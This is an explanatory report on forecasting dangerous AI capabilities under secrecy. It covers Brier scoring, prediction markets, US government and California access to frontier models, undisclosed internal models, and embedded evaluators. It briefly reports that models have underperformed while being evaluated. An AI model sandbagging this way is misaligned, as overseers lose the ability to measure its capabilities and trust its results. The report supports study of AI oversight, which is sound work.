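# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities when the key facts are secret

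## What it means to forecast a hidden AI capability

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating how likely it is that AI models have, or will have by some date, abilities that could cause severe harm through misuse or through a model acting outside its operators' control. Such abilities include finding and exploiting flaws in software and helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies need these estimates to decide whether to release a model and how closely to guard it, and governments need them to decide how urgently to repair their own computer systems. The work resembles forecasting elections or wars, except that much of the evidence already exists and the people who have it are keeping it secret.

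### Capability, timing and harm

A person who forecasts "AI and bioweapons" may be estimating what a model can do today, forecasting when a capability will first appear, or forecasting harm in the world. Each task requires different evidence, and a forecaster can do well at one and badly at another.

A survey about biological weapons shows the difference between forecasting harm and forecasting when AI will reach a capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach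 the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The harm estimate therefore depended on a fact about the present that most of the respondents had wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose the yearly risk is 1.5% if the capability exists and 0.3% if it does not (a simplification, since the experts' 0.3% already allowed for some chance of it). Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the capability exists should put the risk at 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.42%. Someone who thinks the chance is 90% should put the risk at 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 0.3% = 1.38%, more than three times as high, even if the two agree about the biology.

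An AI model can score high on a test and still give people little practical help in doing harm. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks of the kind involved in rebuilding a virus. The control group had only the internet, while the other group also had AI models from the summer of 2025. Before the results came in, the median forecaster expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to finish the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference well within chance. Those models are far behind the ones of late 2026, so the trial doesn't show how much AI can help a novice now. It does show that forecasters, who had expected the test score to come later than it did, expected the practical effect too early.

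### Why the present needs forecasting too

Even estimating what a model can do today, one of the three jobs, can require forecasting. Most people who need the answer can't test the model because they have no access to it, and those who do have access may need weeks of testing to get a clear answer.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety rules. Its staff had the model, the test results and expert opinions, and they were still unsure. Astra later scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit-writing, but some of those problems may have been in its training data. So the staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and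 had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra met the threshold.

This problem is not limited to one company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judges current methods for measuring what models can do unreliable: many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are meant to, and in experiments models have underperformed while being evaluated. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, acknowledged in its system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview that its capability assessments rely more and more on subjective judgment, partly because the model had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests.

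Outsiders have even less to go on. Before August 7, nobody outside OpenAI's circle could read the results that had alarmed its staff. For them, asking whether the company has a model that can do this is like asking whether it will rain on Friday. Both questions have a definite answer that the forecaster cannot look up, and more evidence may arrive later. The sensible response is a probability, and the methods for forecasting future events also work for hidden present facts with little change.

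### Three barriers

Government classification legally restricts information to people the state has cleared to see it. Under Executive Order 14409 (2026), for example, US agencies measure models' cyber skill with a classified benchmark, and Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers may or may not learn how their own models did. Knowledge of a model and of the test used on it can therefore be split between the company and government officials.

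Commercial confidentiality is a company's own decision to keep its work private. Bengio and colleagues list legitimate reasons for it, including intellectual property and model security, and add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. An undisclosed model is one that people inside a company use before the company has announced or released it. Claude Mythos Preview was for a time such a model. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on February 24, 2026. The public learned of the model 30 days later, on March 26, only because Anthropic had left a draft blog post in an unsecured data store, where Fortune (2026) reviewed it.

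A compartment is a body of secret information open only to named people. Others are excluded even if they hold clearances or work for the same company. Intelligence agencies have long divided their secrets this way, and AI companies now do something similar. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI calls the practice "information tenting" and that, during development of its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, only staff with specific permission could discuss the project with those working on it.

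Someone who gets past one of these barriers may still be stopped by another. An official cleared to see the government's benchmark may know nothing about a company's next model, and an engineer at that company may know just as little if the project is restricted to a group that doesn't include them.

### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

A forecast such as "Astra may well be dangerous" is hard to check, because almost any outcome fits it. A probability is easier to check, though rarely on a single question. Over many questions, an observer can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty will happen. Since about twenty won't, a single event failing to happen proves little by itself.

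A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If three of ten questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who said 30% every time was perfectly calibrated but gave no indication of which three. The Brier score, the usual measure that rewards both qualities, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

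Here are two invented forecasters on three invented questions about an AI company.

| Event, by June 30 | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Squared error | Ben's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases a new model | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| The company reports a theft of model weights | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The company reveals a model it had kept secret | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
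| Brier score (average) | | | 0.163 | | 0.272 |

Ben was closer on two questions out of three and still did worse than a person saying 50% throughout. Squaring the errors penalizes a confident mistake heavily, which suits this subject because the serious error is to be nearly sure that no dangerous model exists when one does. Three questions are far too few to show whether either forecaster is any good.

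The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes an event has probability *p* but states *q*, their expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they say 90% to sound decisive.

Some researchers add the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) uses this method, so a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18 on its scale and 0.09 on the one used here.

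### How a group produces one number

Organizations seldom rely on a single forecaster, and there are two common ways to get one probability out of many people.

In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Dana and colleagues give the example of a contract that pays $100. If it last traded at $60, the market's probability is 60%. A trader who has reason to think the chance is 80% expects to gain $20 on each contract bought at $60, and this buying pushes the price up. Traders with contrary evidence sell. Traders do not have to state or explain their beliefs, but a sudden jump in price may reveal that somebody has learned something, which is a problem if the information is secret.

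In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. The simplest formula is an average, which turns 45%, 60% and 75% into 60%. Better formulas give more weight to recent answers and to people with good records. They then move the result away from 50%, a step known as extremizing, to account for evidence that the forecasters do not share with one another.

Whether markets or polls work better depends a good deal on the formula used to combine the poll responses. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and compared their forecasts on 261 geopolitical events. Market prices beat the plain average of the polls, but polls of people working in teams beat the market when the researchers applied the fuller formula. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.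 Dana and colleagues had 535 market traders state a probability each time they placed an order. Over 113 questions, the plain average of those probabilities scored about 0.142 on the scale used here, the market price 0.114 and the fuller formula 0.105. The gap between the last two could be due to chance. Both methods are reasonable ways to collect judgments, but neither adds evidence that the participants don't have.

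### A working example

This question raises most of the difficulties of forecasting a hidden AI capability: "By a stated date, will a named developer have a model, released or not, that passes a stated threshold of cyber capability?"

OpenAI's Critical level can serve as the threshold. A model meets it if, with no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The question is about present capability if the blank is filled with today's date, and about timing if it is filled with next year's. Neither version is directly about harm, since a company can have such a model and keep it under control.

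The words "released or not" make a large difference. Suppose the developer is OpenAI and the date is August 31, 2026. The answer was very probably yes, given what OpenAI announced the next day about Astra, a model it had been testing for weeks. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates Astra's release to September 3, so the answer was no if the question covered only released models. Some models are never released. In another 2026 report, Fortune described an OpenAI model that played a key role in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI has not released or publicly named that model, and has since deactivated it.

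Several groups have evidence on the question. Company staff with the right internal access see training runs and test results. Outside evaluators may see the model before the public does. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to external groups, including government bodies, for testing. Signals intelligence analysts, who study intercepted communications, could pick up signs of an undisclosed model at a foreign developer. The National Security Agency, which does this work in the United States, is also moving into testing. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary program. The public has company announcements, system cards, the behavior of released models and occasional leaks.

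Only a small group of similar people can see the secret test results, which leaves out a larger and more varied group of forecasters. Colleagues who read the same results and learned to interpret them in the same place tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic disclosed that, late in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent mistakes either. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues describe, the median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to succeed, while the median superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record) expected 16%, much nearer the true 5.2%. The groups were small, and the differences could be due to chance. No one surveyed had secret results to use, so the finding is more about expertise than about access.

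A large public group of forecasters can't make up for its lack of inside information. In the 30 days before the leak, Anthropic's staff were using an early version of a model that, in the company's tests, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Ten thousand well-calibrated outsiders could have given a sensible probability that such a model existed, but they could not have known that people were already using it.

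## Who can see the facts about frontier models

Forecasters who want to know what hidden models can do should first work out who already knows. As of December 2026, company staff see almost everything early, a few US officials see some of it later, and a small number of outside evaluators have begun working inside the companies. Everyone else finds out only through announcements or leaks.

### What the government can see under Executive Order 14409

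Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Department of War and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks. Agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

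The same section directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners", outside organizations that get early access to strengthen critical systems. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure rules, so officials who test a model can't freely describe what they found. Under the section's final provision, nothing in it authorizes the government to require a license, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

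The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, so officials may not learn about a model until well after the company's staff start using it. Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1 and its staff start using it that day. The company plans to release it to trusted partners on May 15 and to the public on June 15. The government's 30 days would begin on April 15, 45 days after staff started using the model and 61 days before the public could. The company could consult the government sooner but is not required to. If it never plans to release the model, the 30 days never begin.

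A voluntary scheme can fail in other ways too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It adds that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

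Section 2 of the order gives officials a less direct view of frontier models. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to check software flaws and coordinate their repair. If the number of serious flaws found with AI rose suddenly, the people running the clearinghouse could infer something about the models involved, even without seeing benchmark scores.

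### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework, which many observers had expected to read. A White House official responded that the administration need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

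The public knows about the framework's contents mostly through people who heard about them at White House meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of the underlying files, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part.

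This framework leaves out open models. That makes little difference to what people can learn after a model's release, because anyone can then download and test it. Before release, though, an open model is as hidden as any other, and the framework gives the government no early access to it.

Many companies know no more than the public does. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organizations on the left and right asking the White House to publish its AI review framework. It also notes that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. A small developer may therefore be unable to tell whether its next model would be covered. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) points out that US allies outside the process have the same difficulty.

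In August, Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued four agencies on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), which explains the suit, argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without legal authority. The order bars licensing, which is evidence against this claim, but outsiders can't check whether officials follow that rule. The government soon released 132 pages of records, almost entirely blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they revealed little beyond the names of two White House officials who had taken part in the discussions.

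On October 30 the government refused to release anything more, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small website that summarized the government's letter and its index of withheld records. The government withheld all 30 records, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another is a draft executive order on AI security. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

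The government gave several grounds, including grave damage to national security and the confidentiality of the customer lists from which officials chose the trusted partners. The national security exemption applies to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework since then, or it may contain classified passages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of early November.

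Forecasters can still learn a little from this refusal. The 28 messages are dated from June 25 to September 17, so officials were apparently already arranging early access to a covered model five weeks before the date on the framework. The index does not name the model or the company.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June 2026, the public's one regular source of government findings about frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month, though the testing continued. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's most powerful model days before a government order led the company to take it offline in June. Its staff therefore still see a good deal, but neither the companies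 nor the rest of the government have any legal duty to listen to them.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt on June 30. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and the companies (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He referred to "reports" of the halt, which suggests that even a senator had learned of it from the press.

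The halt was not quite complete, since some cyber findings about a foreign model still came out after June. In a letter of August 13 from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited a joint assessment that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released in July. It found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and he asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking the assessments. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

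The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though this report keeps the old abbreviation. It has also moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would go to work under the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described an informal arrangement in which the center's officials report to a White House office. Test results may now reach decision-makers faster. But testers who answer to the people deciding on a model's release may feel pressure to produce convenient results, and outsiders can't check for this without published reports.

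There is still a serious case for secrecy. A foreign intelligence service could use a detailed account of what a model can attack to decide which model is worth stealing. A developer could adjust a model to score just below a public threshold. Public test problems can get into training data, as may have happened with Astra. Companies may also show officials more if they trust those officials to keep it secret. Budd accepted part of this case, calling the NSA's expertise critical and acknowledging the risk that adversaries will steal the technology.

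The reasons for secrecy are strongest for test problems, working attacks and customer lists, and much weaker for a simple statement of whether a model reached a threshold. CAISI's public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products, which is also an argument against a blanket rule of secrecy. Secrecy can also hide errors in the test, which proposals for independent review of the classified benchmark are meant to address.

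### Undisclosed models

The largest gap in the government's view is the period when a company is using a model it hasn't announced. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". Companies have ordinary reasons for the delay, since engineers need weeks to train a model to refuse harmful requests, build the systems that run it and reduce its cost. Meanwhile, staff use the model, partly to help build the next one. The institute estimated that these internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

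The June export controls show how a rule that names specific models can miss newer ones. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after learning that users could get around their safeguards. The ban applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company responded by cutting off all users. According to a reportedly leaked text, Commerce's letter covered those two models by name, so it would not have covered a successor to Mythos that some reports suggested finished training in late June. Commerce lifted or eased the restrictions by the end of the month.

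The executive order has a similar gap, because its 30-day access applies only to models that a company plans to release. It does let developers ask about models "under development", but the institute finds it unclear whether this includes any government testing, or at what stage. The government may never get access to some developers' models. The institute's example is Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which has never released a model.

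Government officials sometimes learn about undisclosed models before release, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview and Astra, so the institute somewhat overstates its case when it calls such models "entirely unknown" to the government. But officials have no assurance that they will learn about them, and when a company tells them nothing, they don't know whether it has anything to report.

The institute offers three remedies, each of which would start from the moment a model matches or beats the company's own best result on the classified benchmark:

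- **Extend the voluntary framework.** Agencies could read "under development" to include undisclosed models and ask for access as soon as a model reaches that level.
- **Require access.** The president could oblige top companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies at once.
- **Require or invite regular reports.** Companies could report monthly on their best internal models, including benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to them and any security weaknesses.

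Extending the framework would be the simplest change, but a company could still decline. Compulsory access would cover reluctant companies, but section 3 of the order does not authorize a permit system, so the president would probably need another legal basis. Compulsory access would also put copies of the most valuable models, or connections to them, in more places. Monthly reports would reveal less about each model and depend on the companies' honesty, but they might be the most useful option for forecasting because they would produce a dated series of measurements that included uneventful months.

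With all three, a company may not know that its new model has reached the level that triggers disclosure, because the benchmark is classified and the company may be unable to run it. Agencies would have to share the benchmark with some cleared staff at each company or run it themselves on every model that might plausibly reach that level.

Little public evidence suggests that the government has closed the gap since July. If anything, the August framework moved away from the institute's advice. Axios reported that officials at the White House meetings encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, rather than early versions. Officials then avoid testing a version that will soon change, but they also learn about each model later. In late September, Trump announced a voluntary safety pact after meeting the heads of several AI companies (TechSpot, *Trump unveils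 voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). In October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). A voluntary pact can reveal undisclosed models only when companies choose to report them.

### Outside evaluators

Since October 2026, the outsiders with the best view of a company's unreleased models have probably been embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given this kind of access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The company compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

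METR's access at Anthropic is comparable to a bank examiner's, but METR has less power because it is there at the company's invitation, whereas the law requires banks to admit their examiners.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies deceptive behavior in models, Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

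Delays are harder for forecasters to detect than marked redactions, which show that something is missing. Someone who sees no report in December can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing, are still working, or have agreed to wait. METR now has agreements with both companies, but confidentiality presumably prevents its staff from freely combining evidence about the two rival models.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models but has no direct regulatory powers. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AI companies publish some of its findings. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The difference may reflect what CAISI could publish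 more than what it discovered. The two bodies have agreed to share research and testing, so British findings may reach American officials, but public documents don't show how much they exchange. It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the US framework.

### Reports to California and protections for whistleblowers

California requires large AI developers to give the state information that they share only voluntarily under the federal framework. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires these developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Because the summaries concern internal use, they can cover a model that the company has never announced. They are due every three months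 unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

The state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment and does not test the model. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests and tells the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The duty applies only to developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power (more than 10²⁶ operations) and have annual revenue above $500 million. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product on the market, would probably fall below the revenue threshold. It is the only company that the America First Policy Institute names as invisible to the federal government, and it may be invisible to California's government too.

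SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. An engineer in another department who sees an alarming result may not have the same protection, and journalists and outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients.

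Federal law offers narrower routes. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Possessing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation, so the act may not help an employee who simply thinks the government should know about one. Intelligence staff can take an urgent concern about classified matters to an inspector general and, through that office, to the intelligence committees in Congress. None of these routes informs the public, and an outside forecaster may never learn that anyone used them.

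### The OpenAI dismissals

People learn much of what they know about a company informally, when a researcher mentions a strange result to an evaluator who then asks to see it. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely researchers can share such information. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

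The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to enforce its rules, and many employees would worry about a rule they could break by talking to an approved evaluator in the wrong way. Staff could become more cautious whichever account is true. OpenAI's agreements in November gave METR and the other assessors a formal channel, but evaluators who use one mostly get answers to the questions they think to ask.

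An evaluator should be much less reassured by hearing nothing when a company's staff are cautious about what they mention. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has an alarming test result in 30 of 100 similar situations, and that staff would mention it to the evaluator within a month in 60% of those 30 cases. The evaluator then hears nothing in 12 of the 30 cases with an alarming result and in all 70 without one, so a month of silence lowers the chance of an alarming result from 30% to 12 in 82, or about 15%. If staff become cautious and mention it only 20% of the time, the evaluator hears nothing in 24 of the 30 cases, and silence lowers the chance only to 24 in 94, or about 26%.

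### Access in December 2026

| Party | Facts it can see | Typical delay | Limits on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff with project access | Training runs, internal tests and undisclosed models | Little or none | Confidentiality rules and compartments; some legal protection for reporting dangers to officials |
| NSA and other reviewing agencies | Classified benchmark results; covered models that companies submit | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; earlier if the company asks for a decision | Classification and nondisclosure rules |
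| CAISI | Its own tests of frontier models | Varies; sometimes before release | Very few published findings since June 2026 |
| Trusted partners | Covered models before public release | After any government review | Identities and terms are not public |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Short | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto reports |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Matters within each agreed scope | Depends on the scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
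| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies share, and open models | Before release for some models | Some findings appear in its own reports or the companies' safety documents |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of large developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Usually up to three months | Exempt from public records law; only staff who need the summaries may see them |
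| The public and open forecasting groups | Announcements, safety documents, released models and leaks | Weeks to months; 30 days for Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leak | None on public information |

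## How much the hidden facts improve a forecast

As far as anyone can tell, access to an AI company's secrets gives forecasters a head start of about two months. That can nearly double the probability they assign to an event in the next three months, but it barely changes the probability for the next three years. Outsiders' forecasts of AI have been off by much more than two months, and secrecy explains only part of the error.

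### How far ahead insiders are

The most explicit estimate is a guess by Buck in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Buck would find a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that comes with it, as useful as a crystal ball showing everything Buck will know 2.5 months from now. The company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but nobody has done a proper survey.

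The guess applies to a well-connected researcher who already hears industry rumors, so a forecaster without those contacts would gain more from the job. It also concerns information useful for making AI go well, which is broader than forecasting. Buck thinks the most valuable secrets are about how companies train models to behave safely, followed by what new models can do, and lastly algorithms. Employees also learn only some of one company's secrets. Buck estimates that becoming a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive.

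The lead has varied widely between models. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage, when a model learns to predict text) about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using the model. Buck attributes the shorter delays mainly to competition.

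The America First Policy Institute doesn't explain how it arrived at its similar figure of two months for undisclosed models. Its one example is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. For most of that time, the public couldn't use o3 but knew it existed.

Both figures are judgments. The closest thing to a measurement comes from a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which plots the scores of Anthropic's public and internal models. The scores use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculated the daily gap between public and internal models from late February to late September 2026 and found that it averaged about 5 points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*,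 reads the recent trend on the same chart as 29 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is about two months of progress.

This agrees well with both guesses, but it covers only a few models from one company over seven months. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the people who built it had access even earlier. Some gaps were much shorter, including two that dprkay estimates at about three weeks.

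Converting points to months also depends on the speed of progress. METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before. At the old speed, a 5-point gap would have represented about four months of progress. When progress speeds up, the gap in capability can therefore grow even if the lead in months stays the same or shrinks.

Buck expects competition to shorten the lead at first, but says it may grow later. A company whose AI speeds up its own research might pull so far ahead that it faces little pressure to release its best models. Companies may increasingly sell finished products, which reveal less about the underlying model. Staff may also become more careful about gossip. But new laws or pressure from employees could force companies to disclose more.

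Early access to a model may be worth more than the length of the delay before release suggests. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that having Astra before its release let the company bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has an interest in promoting the model, and his remark is about productivity, but a forecaster who knew about those plans would have expected the products sooner.

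### What a lead of 2.5 months is worth

The value of a lead depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about the date. Suppose an outsider's forecast for when some model will cross a threshold of cyber capability is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 6 months from now and a standard deviation of 4 months. Three months is 0.75 standard deviations before the mean, so the chance of crossing by then is 23%. If an insider's information moves the mean 2.5 months earlier, to 3.5 months, the chance rises to 45%.

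Now suppose the threshold is much harder to reach, with a mean time to crossing of 36 months and a standard deviation of 18. The outsider puts the chance of a crossing within three years at 50%. The same shift of 2.5 months raises that estimate only to 56%.

| Question | Outsider's forecast | Mean 2.5 months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model already crossed the nearer threshold? | 7% | 19% |
| Will one cross it within 3 months? | 23% | 45% |
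| Will one cross the harder threshold within 3 years? | 50% | 56% |

The shift is 0.63 standard deviations in the first case (2.5 ÷ 4) and only 0.14 in the second (2.5 ÷ 18). Secret information is therefore most useful for questions about the present and the next few months, such as whether to repair a vulnerable computer system now. It is much less useful for a ten-year plan, unless it also changes the forecaster's view of how fast AI is improving.

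Outsiders who know that companies are usually 2.5 months ahead of their public models can make part of this correction themselves by moving the mean of their forecast earlier. They still don't know how far this company's current lead is from that average, because that remains secret.

Suppose the lead is equally likely to be one month or four. An insider who knows its length would put the chance of a crossing within three months at 31% if the lead is one month and 60% if it is four. An outsider who knows only the two possibilities should say 45%, and one who ignores the lead says 23%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.227 for the insider, 0.248 for the outsider who corrects for the lead and 0.299 for the one who ignores it. Correcting for the lead therefore provides about 70% of the possible improvement, and knowing its actual length provides the other 30%.

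The result reverses if leads are very uneven. Suppose there is no lead in three cases out of four and a ten-month lead, like o1's, in the fourth. The average is still 2.5 months. An insider would forecast 23% when there is no lead and 96% when there is one, while an outsider's best forecast would be 41%. The outsider's correction then provides only a quarter of the improvement, and knowing the actual lead provides the rest. A government deciding how much to spend on access therefore needs to know how much leads vary as well as their average.

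### What open forecasts missed

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk made a large error on a capability question. They expected AI to match top virologists years later than it did. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* describes the test used for this comparison. Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that matched their expertise.

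Secrecy can explain only a little of the forecasts' error. OpenAI announced o3 about four months before releasing it, while the forecasts were wrong by more than five years. Seeing the newest model before its release would have removed only part of the error unless it also changed the forecaster's idea of how quickly models were improving, which anyone could have studied in the models already released.

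Some of the relevant information may not have existed yet. Until someone gave o3 the virology test, OpenAI's own staff couldn't know its score. Giving more people access to existing documents can reveal a secret capability, but someone has to run a test to reveal an unmeasured one.

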